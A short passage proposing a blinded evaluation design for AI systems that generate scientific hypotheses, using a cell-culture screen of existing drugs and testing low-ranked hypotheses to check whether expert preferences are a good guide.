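A fair comparison should measure how good a system's top few hypotheses are, since a laboratory may test only those. Experts could first compare all the versions. A laboratory could then test the top hypotheses from the version they preferred and from the plain model, without knowing which system proposed each one. A cell-culture screen of existing drugs would suit this design, because the same procedure can test every candidate. The laboratory should also test some hypotheses that the experts ranked low. If those succeeded as often as the ones ranked high, the experts' preferences would be a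 poor guide to which version to use.
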